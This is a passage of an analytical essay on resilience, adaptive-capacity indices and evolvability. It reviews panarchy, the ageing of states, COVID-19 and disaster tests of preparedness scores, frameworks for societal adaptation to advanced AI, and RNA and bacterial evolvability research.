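*Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later* (MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues, 2022) follows up a 2006 paper in which Walker and others listed 14 propositions for later researchers to test. Of the 627 publications that cited the 2006 paper, 302 referred to none of the propositions. The proposition that matters most for optionality is that a system can reorganise in several different ways after a release. Fourteen publications referred to it, but none discussed that possibility. The publications also rarely mentioned "revolt" and "memory", the links between levels that distinguish a panarchy from a single cycle.

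The harshest verdict is in *The adaptive cycles of woodlands, croplands, rangelands, and fisheries* (2024), which covers 112 studies. It finds that researchers applied the theory haphazardly, with no procedure to stop them from fitting their data to the path they expected, and proposes a seven-step procedure for testing the theory. Some ecologists are more optimistic. *Novelty, variability, and resilience*, a study of a marine ecosystem, cites Sundstrom and Allen's argument that the cycle is a general feature of complex adaptive systems and more than a metaphor.

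Some of the theory's claims are testable, such as that resilience falls before a release, that outside help speeds recovery and that frequent small fires prevent large ones. Abel and colleagues began testing the theory against four regional histories from Zimbabwe and Australia. The cases generally did not show the expected order of phases or a loss of resilience before release, but they mostly supported the idea that slowly changing conditions control resilience.

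The claim that all complex systems follow the cycle is much closer to metaphor. Its supporters allow phases to occur out of order, systems to stall in traps, and breakdowns to leave a system's visible composition unchanged, so almost any history fits the theory. The claim that modern civilization is "late in the conservation phase" is also a metaphor until somebody specifies what to measure and what result would show the claim is wrong.

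### Do states become brittle with age?

A related idea is that political orders lose resilience as they mature. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, tested this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. If states don't age, a state that has lasted 200 years is no more likely to end in the coming year than a new one. An earlier study of 42 empires had found this pattern.

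Scheffer and colleagues studied far more cases and got a different result. In both a database of 324 premodern states and another of 291 polities, the risk of ending rose over roughly the first two centuries and then stayed about level. The pattern held even when dynasties were excluded, as Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, explains in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). A person's risk of dying rises much more steeply, doubling about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

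The rise in risk fits the idea that maturity brings rigidity. The plateau fits less well, because a state that keeps growing more rigid should also keep growing more fragile. The plateau may be a statistical effect. If some states are sturdier from the start, the weak ones disappear early, and the average risk among the survivors can level off even while each survivor's own risk keeps rising. The study did not measure connectedness, and the causes it proposes, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth for an elite, remain hypotheses.

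The end of a state can also mean different things. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that the dates reflect rough expert agreement and mark events ranging from the collapse of a whole society to a coup or Rome's change from republic to empire. Some of these events would have given people more choice about their future and others less, so the risk of termination can't measure optionality. It could still help show how long lock-in might last.

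### Does frequent trouble make a population tougher?

The cycle also suggests that societies can benefit from repeated smaller releases. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, looked for this benefit in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dates as an index of population, as in the study of Neolithic Europe, and fitted a growth curve for each region. They identified 154 downturns, in which the index fell significantly below the curve, with a median length of 98 years.

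Each downturn received two scores. Let b be the index at the start, x its lowest point and e its value at the end:

Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If the index falls from 100 to 60 and then recovers to 90, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. A resilience of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means no recovery.

The frequency of downturns had a stronger relationship with the resistance and resilience scores than any other factor Riris and colleagues examined. The effect sizes were 0.46 for resistance and 0.29 for resilience, on a scale where 1 would mean that frequency explained all the variation. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which food production may have exposed people to more downturns but also helped them learn to cope. They suggest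 that survivors passed on useful knowledge and strengthened their ties with neighbours, but they did not test this.

The measure of frequency weakens the result. It divides each downturn's place in its region's sequence by the length of that downturn. A fifth downturn that lasts 50 years therefore has a frequency of 100 per thousand years, while one that lasts 500 years has a frequency of 10. Short downturns count as frequent, and they may also be shallow because the population had less time to fall. That would produce some of the correlation between frequency and resistance even if nobody had learned anything.

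*Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* found that forests regrew faster where past disturbances had been more frequent, but warns that modern human disturbances are often unlike the natural ones forests have adapted to. The same caution applies to societies, since experience of many droughts may not help people cope with a new kind of weapon or a failure of the AI systems they depend on.

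The two historical studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because a population can recover from trouble many times while the states that govern it rise and fall.

### When choices open and close

According to the theory, choice narrows during conservation and widens after release. The narrowing is plausible, because each part of a mature order depends on many others, so changing a tax or a power grid disrupts much else. But zu Castell and Schrenk's measure of potential would not reflect this narrowing, because it tends to peak during conservation, when people are supposed to have the least room to change course.

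The second half is weaker, because release removes constraints but also destroys resources. Abel and colleagues define release by a large loss of capital, including skills, money, infrastructure and trust. A society that has just lost its government may therefore lack the means to build the future its people want.

Two cases in Abel and colleagues show the difference. The Zimbabwean ranchers who switched from cattle to wildlife had an alternative ready before the drought of 1991–92 forced them to sell their herds. Wildlife ranching had been developing since 1960, and a 1975 law gave landowners control over the wild animals on their land. The ranchers also had subsidies for fencing and restocking. By contrast, 300 families moved onto two commercial ranches near where the Shashe and Limpopo rivers meet after 2001, and the government did not deliver the fencing, water and cattle dips it had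 planned. The settlers lost their livestock to drought and disease and said they were worse off than before.

The ranchers' option therefore came largely from work done during the conservation phase, and the drought mainly forced them to use it. This suggests that a society that wants to keep its futures open should develop alternatives while its present order still functions, and deliberately replace parts of that order. Arden's law on AI, for example, lapses every twenty years. Each lapse is a small, deliberate release because it reopens a settled question without destroying the courts and offices needed to answer it.

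### A civilization with nothing above it

Panarchy gives a reason to be especially wary of global collapse. In the cases Abel and colleagues studied, resources from a larger scale were often a key to recovery. A drought-stricken district can turn to its national government, and Greece could turn to the rest of Europe. A global civilization has no larger human society to turn to and no other civilization to copy. The recoveries in the radiocarbon record may also have depended on outsiders, because the index measures human activity in a region but doesn't distinguish newcomers from earlier inhabitants.

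The biosphere is larger and slower than civilization, and would still provide soil, rain and wild species. Books, seed stores and isolated communities could preserve some of the rest. But the same collapse might damage these too, and nobody has tested whether they could substitute for an intact neighboring society. The claim that release widens choice is based on forests surrounded by other forests, so it gives little reason to expect a good outcome from a global collapse.

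### An order that never reaches release

A highly automated order raises the opposite problem. Suppose Brack's AI systems detect every shortage and protest early and correct them at once. Small releases stop happening, as they do in a forest where fire crews put out every small fire. On one reading of the theory, unresolved problems then build up unseen, and the corrections dangerously delay a collapse that will be larger when it comes. On another, Brack is in a rigidity trap and stays locked in for as long as somebody has the resources to keep making the corrections. The theory doesn't specify which of these outcomes to expect.

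History gives some reason to expect a regime to end eventually, since even the oldest premodern states still faced a substantial risk of ending. A regime with a constant 0.5% chance of ending each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting another thousand years. If automation cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, that chance would be about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on whether AI can lower the risk, which we can't determine from the premodern record. Conquest and coups ended many of those states, but both would be much harder in a world order with no foreign enemies and with machines in place of soldiers.

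## Adaptive capacity: how it is scored and whether the scores predict anything

Governments need to know in advance how well a society would handle new trouble, and the long historical records behind resilience research rarely help with that. A common alternative is to score a society on what it has now, such as hospital beds, emergency plans and trained engineers. A reliable score would be a practical proxy for optionality, because anyone could calculate it before trouble arrives.

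The research behind these scores distinguishes coping, adaptive and transformative capacity. In a town that floods, coping capacity gets people through the flood and the clean-up, and includes boats, pumps and shelters. Adaptive capacity is the resources, institutions and skills that let the town adjust over the following years, for instance by widening drains and changing building rules. Transformative capacity, which is close to what Walker and colleagues call transformability, would let the whole town move to higher ground.

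Walker and colleagues expected a tension between protecting a system and preparing to replace it. The same tension arises here, but a single total does not show it. For example, a town that spends its budget on a higher flood wall has less money for moving.

### How an index is built

Someone who builds an index first chooses indicators, which stand in for things that nobody can measure directly. The indicators come in different units, so the next step is to rescale them. One common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1:

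s = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here x is a country's raw figure and s is its score. The builder then gives each score a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the scores. With two indicators, the two usual formulas are

Arithmetic mean = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂

Geometric mean = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂

Suppose country A is excellent at detecting epidemics but poor at treating the sick, while country B is middling at both. With equal weights, the results are:

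| Country | Detection | Treatment | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A ranks first on the arithmetic mean because its laboratories make up for its hospitals. B ranks first on the geometric mean, which is reduced by uneven scores and is zero if either indicator is zero. Using the geometric mean makes sense if a country needs both abilities to save lives, but only evidence about epidemics can show whether it does.

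The other choices matter as much. Even with the arithmetic mean, B comes first if detection has a weight below 3/7 (about 43%). Rescaling can also reverse the order. Suppose the detection score is based on laboratories per million people, which range from 0 to 10 across the index. A has 9 and B has 5. If a country with 20 joins the index, A's detection score drops to 0.45 and B's to 0.25. The arithmetic mean now puts B ahead, by 0.425 to 0.375, although nothing has changed in either country.

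Real indices disagree for reasons like these. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2017) compared five prominent American indices, three of resilience and two of vulnerability. One uses 12 indicators and another 75. One rescales with a method like the one above, two use each figure's distance from the average, and another adds up percentile ranks. Correlations between pairs of resilience indices ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Depending on the index, the county that contains Tampa, Florida, could look better prepared than its neighbours, worse prepared or about the same.

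All five indices weight either individual indicators or categories of indicators equally. Equal weighting is still a choice. If one category has two indicators and another has ten, weighting the categories equally makes each indicator in the smaller category count five times as much as each one in the larger.

### Adapting to advanced AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies a distinction from climate policy to AI. Cutting emissions limits climate change itself, while adaptation reduces the damage from the change that still happens. Similarly, a government can restrict which AI systems companies build and release, or it can assume AI will spread and reduce the resulting harm.

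They want more adaptation mainly because restrictions get harder to enforce as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule tied to a fixed level of capability would eventually have to cover very small developers, perhaps even individuals. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical students.

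Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. The company could make it hard to find out who works there (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief can't rely on what he steals (remedy).

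To do this repeatedly, a society has to identify and assess the risks, do the same for possible responses, then carry out the best responses and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the ability to run this cycle resilience, though it is closer to adaptive capacity than to resilience in Holling's sense of distance from a threshold. The cycle can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and some harms from AI might become irreversible before a society completes one cycle.

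In one of their examples, which bears directly on lock-in, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because doing so seems efficient, until people can no longer oversee the results. The suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, much as competition authorities act against harmful business practices. This would preserve the option to reverse course only if the agencies could still function without the systems they were removing.

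Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, set out to measure how ready a country is for the risks of advanced AI. Their framework (SCAF) sorts indicators into three categories:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poverty or heavy reliance on online services.
- Coping capacity covers resources for the immediate aftermath of a shock, such as medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staff.
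- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training future security specialists and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues tried it on Australia, using public data, and reported each indicator separately without a total. They concluded that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its checks on purchases of dangerous materials and its government's cybersecurity.

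They also admitted that they had no baseline. They had not defined adequate resilience or collected comparable figures for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia was ready. Many of their sources were rankings, and a high rank may only mean that other countries are worse. Australia ranked second in the world for oversight of hazardous biological research, but it scored only 50% and did not require synthetic DNA to be screened before sale. An international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top tier, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

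Some indicators are also only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. The trial used the number of Australians with developer accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals. This measure counts a hobbyist who makes games the same as an expert who protects power stations.

Interest in societal resilience has grown since then. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to AI agents and the role of companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) devotes a chapter to resilience, including measures such as DNA screening, cyberattack response plans, media literacy programmes and human oversight of AI systems. It describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested" and finds little concrete evidence that most of the measures work against AI risks.

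*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, makes the clearest case for acting anyway. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making the models safe can be only one defence among many, and they call resilience the most neglected. They also think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI capability. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to test drugs. Kapoor and colleagues therefore value existing institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms.

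If they are right, adaptive capacity affects how much a society gains from AI as well as how much harm it avoids. That is a reason to build the capacity, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure it. The best evidence on measurement comes from older indices, whose scores can be compared with what happened in real shocks.

### A test on COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The pandemic was an unusually fair test of these scores because nobody could have adjusted them to fit it.

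The scores did badly in the first tests. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared two sets of scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries rated as better prepared tended to have slightly more deaths. The correlation was 0.31 for the Global Health Security Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment run through the World Health Organization. Once the study allowed for other differences between countries, neither score predicted deaths, but age did. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over went with a death rate about 10% higher. The scores were also poor predictors of how soon a country would find its first case, which depended much more on air travel from China.

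Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, argued that such studies had judged the index too soon. In 20 European countries, the correlation between the score and COVID-19 deaths per head was +0.52 in July 2020 but had disappeared by the end of that year. It then reached −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per head in the longer run. The early figures partly reflected where the virus struck first. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later.

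Goldschmidt's result only partly supports the index. He also looked at excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier years and so don't depend on how well a country tests for the virus. By July 2021, excess deaths had a correlation of −0.69 with the index and −0.71 with national income per head. In these 20 countries, the index, which is built from 140 questions, predicted excess deaths no better than income per head alone.

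In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tracked excess deaths in 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weak in later years, when excess deaths had fallen almost everywhere. When they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. They concluded that the index indicates a country's general level of development better than it predicts deaths among similar countries.

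The study also helps explain the odd early results. In 2020 and 2021, deaths other than officially reported COVID-19 deaths were about 10% above normal in the typical emerging economy, but close to normal in advanced ones. Some of the excess deaths probably came from disrupted health care and others from undiagnosed infections. A rich country with plenty of tests can therefore look worse than a poor one when researchers compare only reported deaths, as Haider and colleagues did.

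Jang and colleagues' conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves fewer countries in each and a narrower range of scores, which makes a real effect harder to detect. They also used the 2021 edition of the index, so their scores, unlike those in the other two studies, were not fixed before the pandemic.

### A test on American disasters

Bakkensen and colleagues tested the five indices on disasters in ten southeastern states from 2000 to 2012. The data covered more than 67,000 cases of a disaster hitting a county, which together caused over $170 billion in property damage and killed 3,394 people. They checked whether each index was related to three outcomes in the expected direction, after controlling for factors such as how often disasters hit a county and how much was exposed to them.

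| Index | Property damage | Deaths | Disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities | wrong | no clear link | wrong |
| Community Disaster Resilience Index | right | right | no clear link |
| Resilience Capacity Index | right | right | no clear link |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) | right | no clear link | right |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | right | right | wrong |

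None of the five indices was right on all three outcomes. Counties that scored as more resilient on the widely cited Baseline index suffered more property damage. That result is harder to dismiss than the results for disaster declarations, which are the least reliable outcome because politics influences them.

A score can also have the expected relationship with damage and still predict little of it. Even with the other factors included, the statistical models explained only 4% to 10% of the variation in damage. The Resilience Capacity Index used data from 2009 and 2010, although many of the disasters had struck earlier. A hurricane can make a county poorer and so lower its later score, in which case the score partly reflects damage that has already happened.

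The test also mostly covers a disaster's immediate effects. Damage and deaths depend on how strong the buildings are and how well people cope during the disaster, while adaptive capacity should show up years later, for instance in whether a town has rebuilt in a safer place. Bakkensen and colleagues suggest using school closures and population change to test recovery and adaptation. Without such tests, nobody knows whether the indices measure adaptive capacity in particular.

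### Why high scores can mislead

Part of the problem is that rich countries have more laboratories, more doctors and better records, so almost any list of useful resources will rank them highly. Wealth does protect people, but an index is useful only if it adds information beyond income. This overlap with income is a serious weakness for measuring optionality, because we can't distinguish Arden from Brack by income.

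Capacity can also go unused. The United States scored highest on the health index, but by the time Goldschmidt wrote, its COVID-19 death rate was more than 80 times Taiwan's. Leaders in many countries underestimated the virus at first, and others resisted measures that might frighten people or harm the economy. Goldschmidt concludes that a valid score would require forecasting what governments will do as well as what they can do, and he doubts that anyone can forecast that.

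Failing to use capacity matters less for optionality than for saving lives, because a government that could close its borders but chooses not to still has that option. As with past transformations, outcomes such as death rates are a poor guide to what a country could have done.

A third problem arises when people act on the score. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose well-run health ministries usually write emergency plans and badly run ones usually don't, so counting plans is a fair way to tell them apart. If donors begin to reward countries for having a plan, the badly run ministries will write one too, and the count will no longer distinguish them. The reward may even do harm if officials write plans when they should be training nurses.

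The COVID-19 and disaster studies did not test for score inflation, but the proposed uses of SCAF would create an incentive for it. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use a country's score to decide which safeguards to apply there. A government that wanted fewer restrictions on a powerful model would then benefit from looking well prepared, as would a company that wanted to sell the model. Some indicators would be easy to inflate. For example, a government could raise the number of GitHub accounts by having every student open one.

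### What the scores can still detect

The indices show large differences better than small ones. A country with few laboratories and no emergency service is in more danger than one with plenty of both, even if the difference between ranking fifth and ninth is meaningless.

Individual indicators are often more useful than the total. In Jang and colleagues' analysis of 2021, only two of the health index's six parts had a statistically significant link with excess deaths: early detection and the "risk environment", which covers broad conditions such as political stability. The finding that sellers in Australia need not screen synthetic DNA identifies a specific gap that the government could close, whatever the country's rank.

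Bakkensen and colleagues think indices may be most useful for picking out functions that need closer study. They recommend grouping indicators by function, such as electricity or transport, so that researchers can test each group against a matching outcome. They also point out that purely relative scores don't change if every county improves equally. To measure its progress, a country should therefore track the same raw figures over time.

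Drills would help with both unused capacity and Goodhart's law. Bernardi and colleagues mention practising how to restart a power grid after an attack. A ministry can write a restart plan that it cannot carry out, but faking a restart in front of outside observers is harder.

### Readiness for hazards and freedom to change course

Even an index that predicted deaths and damage perfectly would not measure optionality, because it starts from a list of dangers. SCAF assesses how well a country would handle cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding the loss of human control over AI, the danger most closely connected with lock-in, but left it out of the prototype because nobody had defined it well enough to assess a society's readiness.

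Like the ecological checklist, the adaptation cycle could serve Brack's rulers well. They might identify protests organised with AI as a risk, respond with closer surveillance, and measure whether the protests decline. Bernardi and colleagues do say that risk assessments should consider everyone affected, and Gandhi and colleagues want affected communities to help decide which risks matter. Both conditions concern who directs the adaptive capacity, and SCAF's indicators hardly measure that.

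SCAF's closest indicator is "democracy and peace", which it lists under vulnerability. In the Australian trial, the nearest entry was a score for political and security risk, which covers effective government, control of territory, terrorism and social unrest. Brack might well score better than Arden on this measure, because people in Arden are free to protest in the streets.

Transformative capacity ought to capture the difference, but Gandhi and colleagues placed it under adaptive capacity rather than in its own category. Their examples include AI systems that detect biological threats, defend networks or help with counterterrorism. These tools might transform how a state protects itself, but they would not help its citizens replace one kind of economy or government with another.

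Adaptive capacity still matters in Arden, where voters can remove an AI system only if enough people can work without it. A hundred more engineers would make more of Arden's choices practical, but in Brack they would carry out whatever the rulers wanted. The same increase in the score could therefore accompany a wider range of futures in Arden and a narrower one in Brack.

The difficulty of forecasting is a further limit, even in Arden. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes stronger institutions among its goals for resilience, but acknowledges that unknown future incidents are difficult to prepare for. Goals that people have not yet adopted are at least as difficult to prepare for. Planners can stockpile vaccines against diseases they expect, but they can't list the skills that Arden would need for an economy nobody has thought of yet.

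## Evolvability: how living things keep the ability to produce useful change

Lineages often adapt to conditions that none of their ancestors met, without anyone planning it. Evolvability is the capacity of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation that may prove useful. It is closer to optionality than resilience is, because it concerns forms that do not exist yet as well as the survival of present ones. However, it involves nothing like choice, since natural selection favours whatever reproduces best at the moment, even if that leads to a dead end.

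Biologists use "evolvability" in two senses. It can mean the inherited differences a population already has, which let it respond to selection immediately, such as those between tall and short plants in a field of wheat. It can also mean the ability to generate differences that do not exist yet, such as resistance to a new fungus. A population can have plenty of variation and still be poor at producing more, so each sense needs its own measure.

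### The variation a population already has

A wheat plant may be tall because of its genes or because it grew in good soil, but only the genes reach its seedlings. Geneticists therefore estimate the additive genetic variance, which is roughly the part of the variation in a trait that offspring reliably inherit. Dividing it by the square of the trait's mean gives a measure of evolvability, e, that works for traits of any size:

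e = additive genetic variance / mean²

If leaves average 100 mm in length and the additive genetic variance is 10 mm², e is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. The response to selection is then

Proportional change per generation = e × β

Here β, the selection gradient, measures how strongly selection favors larger values. When β is 1, a plant with leaves 1% longer than average has about 1% more offspring.

Bolstad, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms*, use typical values from earlier studies, an e of 0.1% and a β of 0.9, as an example. With these values, a trait grows by 0.09% per generation and doubles in about 770 generations (ln 2/0.0009). Selection seldom pushes in one direction for that long, but 770 generations is very short compared with the life of most species. If selection instead pulls a trait towards a best value, the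 population can cover half the distance in about 350 generations, even when the pull is fairly weak. Most traits have had ample time to reach their best values, so differences in e should hardly matter in the long run.

They do seem to matter. *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection* (Holstad, Voje and colleagues, 2024) compared e with how far traits had diverged in living and fossil organisms. The team could not measure genetic variation directly in fossils, so they estimated e from differences in the fossils' form, which they had found to be closely related to e in living species. The last column of the table shows the extra divergence associated with a doubling of e, calculated from their results.

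| Comparison | Data | Variation in divergence that e explains | Extra divergence when e doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations within species | 2,011 population means for 280 traits in 33 species | 30% | 38% |
| Different species | 676 species means for 130 traits in 96 species | 12% | 28% |
| Samples within fossil series | 10,594 samples in 589 series from 150 lineages | 37% | 34% |

The fossil samples are also ordered in time, and the e of one sample predicted the size of the change to the next, although it explained only 17% of the variation. *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations* (Opedal, Armbruster and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with several of the same authors, found that 81% of plant populations had diverged in directions where their evolvability was above average.

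Lack of time can't explain these results. The median change in the fossil data was 5%, which moderate selection could produce in 29 generations, but the median gap between samples was about 35,000 years. Holstad and colleagues also argue against statistical artefacts, interbreeding between populations and random drift as general explanations. They suggest that the best value of a trait keeps moving back and forth within limits, and that populations with a low e lag behind it. In their model,

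Variance of the trait mean = variance of the best value × r / (r + a)

where r is how fast the population follows, which is proportional to e, and a is how fast the best value returns to its centre. If r is ten times a, the trait shows 91% of the variance in the best value. If r is a tenth of a, it shows only 9%. Evolvability therefore matters when the environment changes about as fast as the population can follow, or faster.

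The explanation is plausible but unproven. The fossil data fit the model equally well whether r or a is larger, and the model can't account for the link between e and the evolution of fly wings over millions of years. Connections between traits may also be part of the answer. Bolstad and colleagues measured bracts, the leaf-like parts around flowers, in two species of tropical vine. In one species, the average e of the bract measurements fell from 0.40% to about 0.016% when the other measurements had to stay the same. This is one reason biologists are interested in modularity, which lets one part change without disturbing the rest.

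e has a better record than most of the preparedness scores because it predicts changes that weren't used to calculate it. But it measures existing variation, and doesn't show where new variation will come from once selection has used that up.

### Changing the genes without losing the function

New variation begins with mutations, and most mutations either do nothing or do harm. A lineage that keeps mutating therefore risks losing abilities it needs before it gains new ones. RNA shows how a population can explore new variants without losing those abilities.

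An RNA molecule is a chain made from four kinds of chemical letters, and it folds up on itself. Many RNA molecules must fold into a particular shape to work, and computers can predict the basic pattern of folds from the letters. A chain of 12 letters has 4¹², or about 17 million, possible sequences. According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, these fold into 57 shapes, an average of almost 300,000 sequences per shape. But the sequences are spread very unevenly. For chains of 20 letters, 95% of sequences fold into only 10% of the shapes.

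Many sequences with the same shape differ by a single letter. Linking these sequences forms a genotype network, along which a population can drift one mutation at a time while its molecules keep their shape. Sequences in different parts of the network can mutate into different new shapes, so drifting changes which shapes are within reach. This resembles degeneracy, in which different components do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. Almost every shape is a few mutations away from some sequence on any other shape's network.

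But a population can't always reach the right part of the network. *Epistasis can lead to fragmented neutral spaces and contingency in evolution* (2011) found that most of the RNA networks studied break into pieces that single mutations cannot connect. The pieces also differ in how many new shapes lie nearby. Two populations with the same shape may therefore have different prospects because their ancestors happened to start in different pieces.

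### When robustness helps and when it hurts

A genotype is robust if most mutations leave its form or function unchanged. Robustness seems to be the opposite of evolvability. A sequence of 30 letters has 90 neighbours that differ by one letter, and if 80 of them fold into the same shape as the original, at most 10 can fold into a new one.

Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, resolved the conflict by measuring single sequences and whole shapes separately. Among 75,000 RNA sequences, the more robust ones tended to have fewer new shapes one mutation away (correlation −0.64). Among 25,000 shapes, the correlation between robustness and evolvability was +0.55. A robust shape usually has a very large network of sequences, and the neighbourhoods of those sequences contain mostly different shapes. Part of the positive correlation comes from the method. Wagner estimated a shape's evolvability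 by multiplying the number of new shapes in a sample by how common the original shape is, and common shapes tend to be robust.

A simulation gives stronger evidence because it counts the new shapes directly. Wagner started populations of 500 identical sequences, some with a common, robust shape and others with a rare, fragile one. Every sequence mutated once per generation, and if one lost the shape, it died and a survivor took its place. After ten generations, the populations with the robust shape averaged 2,118 new shapes one mutation away, compared with 874 for the others. Fewer members of the robust populations had died, so those populations had built up more variety.

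Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) worked out when this advantage outweighs the disadvantage in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*. Suppose a changed environment favours one of 100 other forms, and each genotype can reach only five of them by a single mutation. A population with one genotype has a 5% chance of being able to reach the favoured form. If it has 50 genotypes, each with its own random set of five, the chance that at least one can reach it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Robustness helps a population accumulate those 50 genotypes. But if every genotype could reach all 100 forms, having more genotypes would not help, and robustness would only make useful mutations rarer.

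In the model, adaptation is therefore fastest at an intermediate level of robustness, if each genotype can reach only some of the forms. RNA easily meets this condition. Draghi and colleagues estimated that a sequence of 40 letters can reach about 19 shapes out of more than 60,000. The result resembles the hump-shaped curve that Biggs and colleagues drew for ecosystems, but here the population's size, its mutation rate and the number of forms within reach determine where the peak falls.

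Having more new forms nearby does not necessarily make a particular one easier to reach. Wagner also picked pairs of shapes at random and counted how many mutations a blind search needed to get from one to the other. The robustness of the starting sequence made almost no difference, because the typical search passed through 63 shapes and the starting point soon stopped mattering. The target's rarity had the clearest effect, with rarer shapes taking longer to find.

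The effect of robustness on evolvability also depends on the timescale. Elena and Sanjuán (2008), in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, used Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. They compared a robust organism, in which 57% of possible mutations were harmful, with a fragile one, in which 89% were. They placed both in an environment that rewarded four new logical tasks. At 0.3 mutations per copy of the genome, the fragile organism's descendants were ahead for about 50 generations before the robust organism's descendants overtook them. At a tenth of that mutation rate, the robust organism's descendants took about 650 generations to move ahead.

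Elena and Sanjuán think robustness slows the early steps because mildly harmful mutations linger in a robust population, so a useful mutation is more likely to appear in an organism that already has a defect. They think the accumulated variety makes up for this later. But when they tested all 62 of their evolved organisms that had mastered the original four tasks, the benefit was small, with correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 at the end. In a harder environment with 77 tasks, the correlation was negative at both the lowest and highest mutation rates they tried.

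There is also some laboratory evidence. In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008), more robust viruses were better at evolving heat tolerance. Draghi and colleagues caution that experiments of this kind compare only high and low robustness. Researchers would have to test many levels in between to see whether evolvability peaks at an intermediate one.

### Selecting for the ability to evolve

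Robust genotypes can spread for reasons unrelated to the future, for instance because their offspring survive more mutations. It is harder to see how selection could favour evolvability itself. Draghi and Wagner (2009) describe a long dispute over whether selection can favour a trait whose benefit comes later. Some biologists thought this required competition between whole groups, while others thought it could happen only in organisms that rarely or never mix their genes. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) notes that producing extra variation also tends to make organisms worse at exploiting their present conditions.

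Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, ran a three-year experiment on the question with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One form of it makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of still liquid, and another makes no cellulose and can live among the mat-builders. The experimenters forced lineages to switch repeatedly between these two forms:

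1. They put mat-building bacteria in a tube of liquid and left it still for six days.
2. They spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for colonies that had stopped making cellulose. One such colony founded the population in the next tube.
3. After three days, they looked for mutants that had started making cellulose again, and used one of those colonies to restart the cycle.
4. Whenever a lineage failed to produce the required form, they declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

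Because each tube started from a single colony, the next form had to arise through a new mutation. The lineages were divided into four groups of eight. One group died out at its 48th switch. In two others, the winning lineages had lost a gene for repairing DNA, which raised their mutation rate across the whole genome at least 300-fold and so made the needed mutations more frequent.

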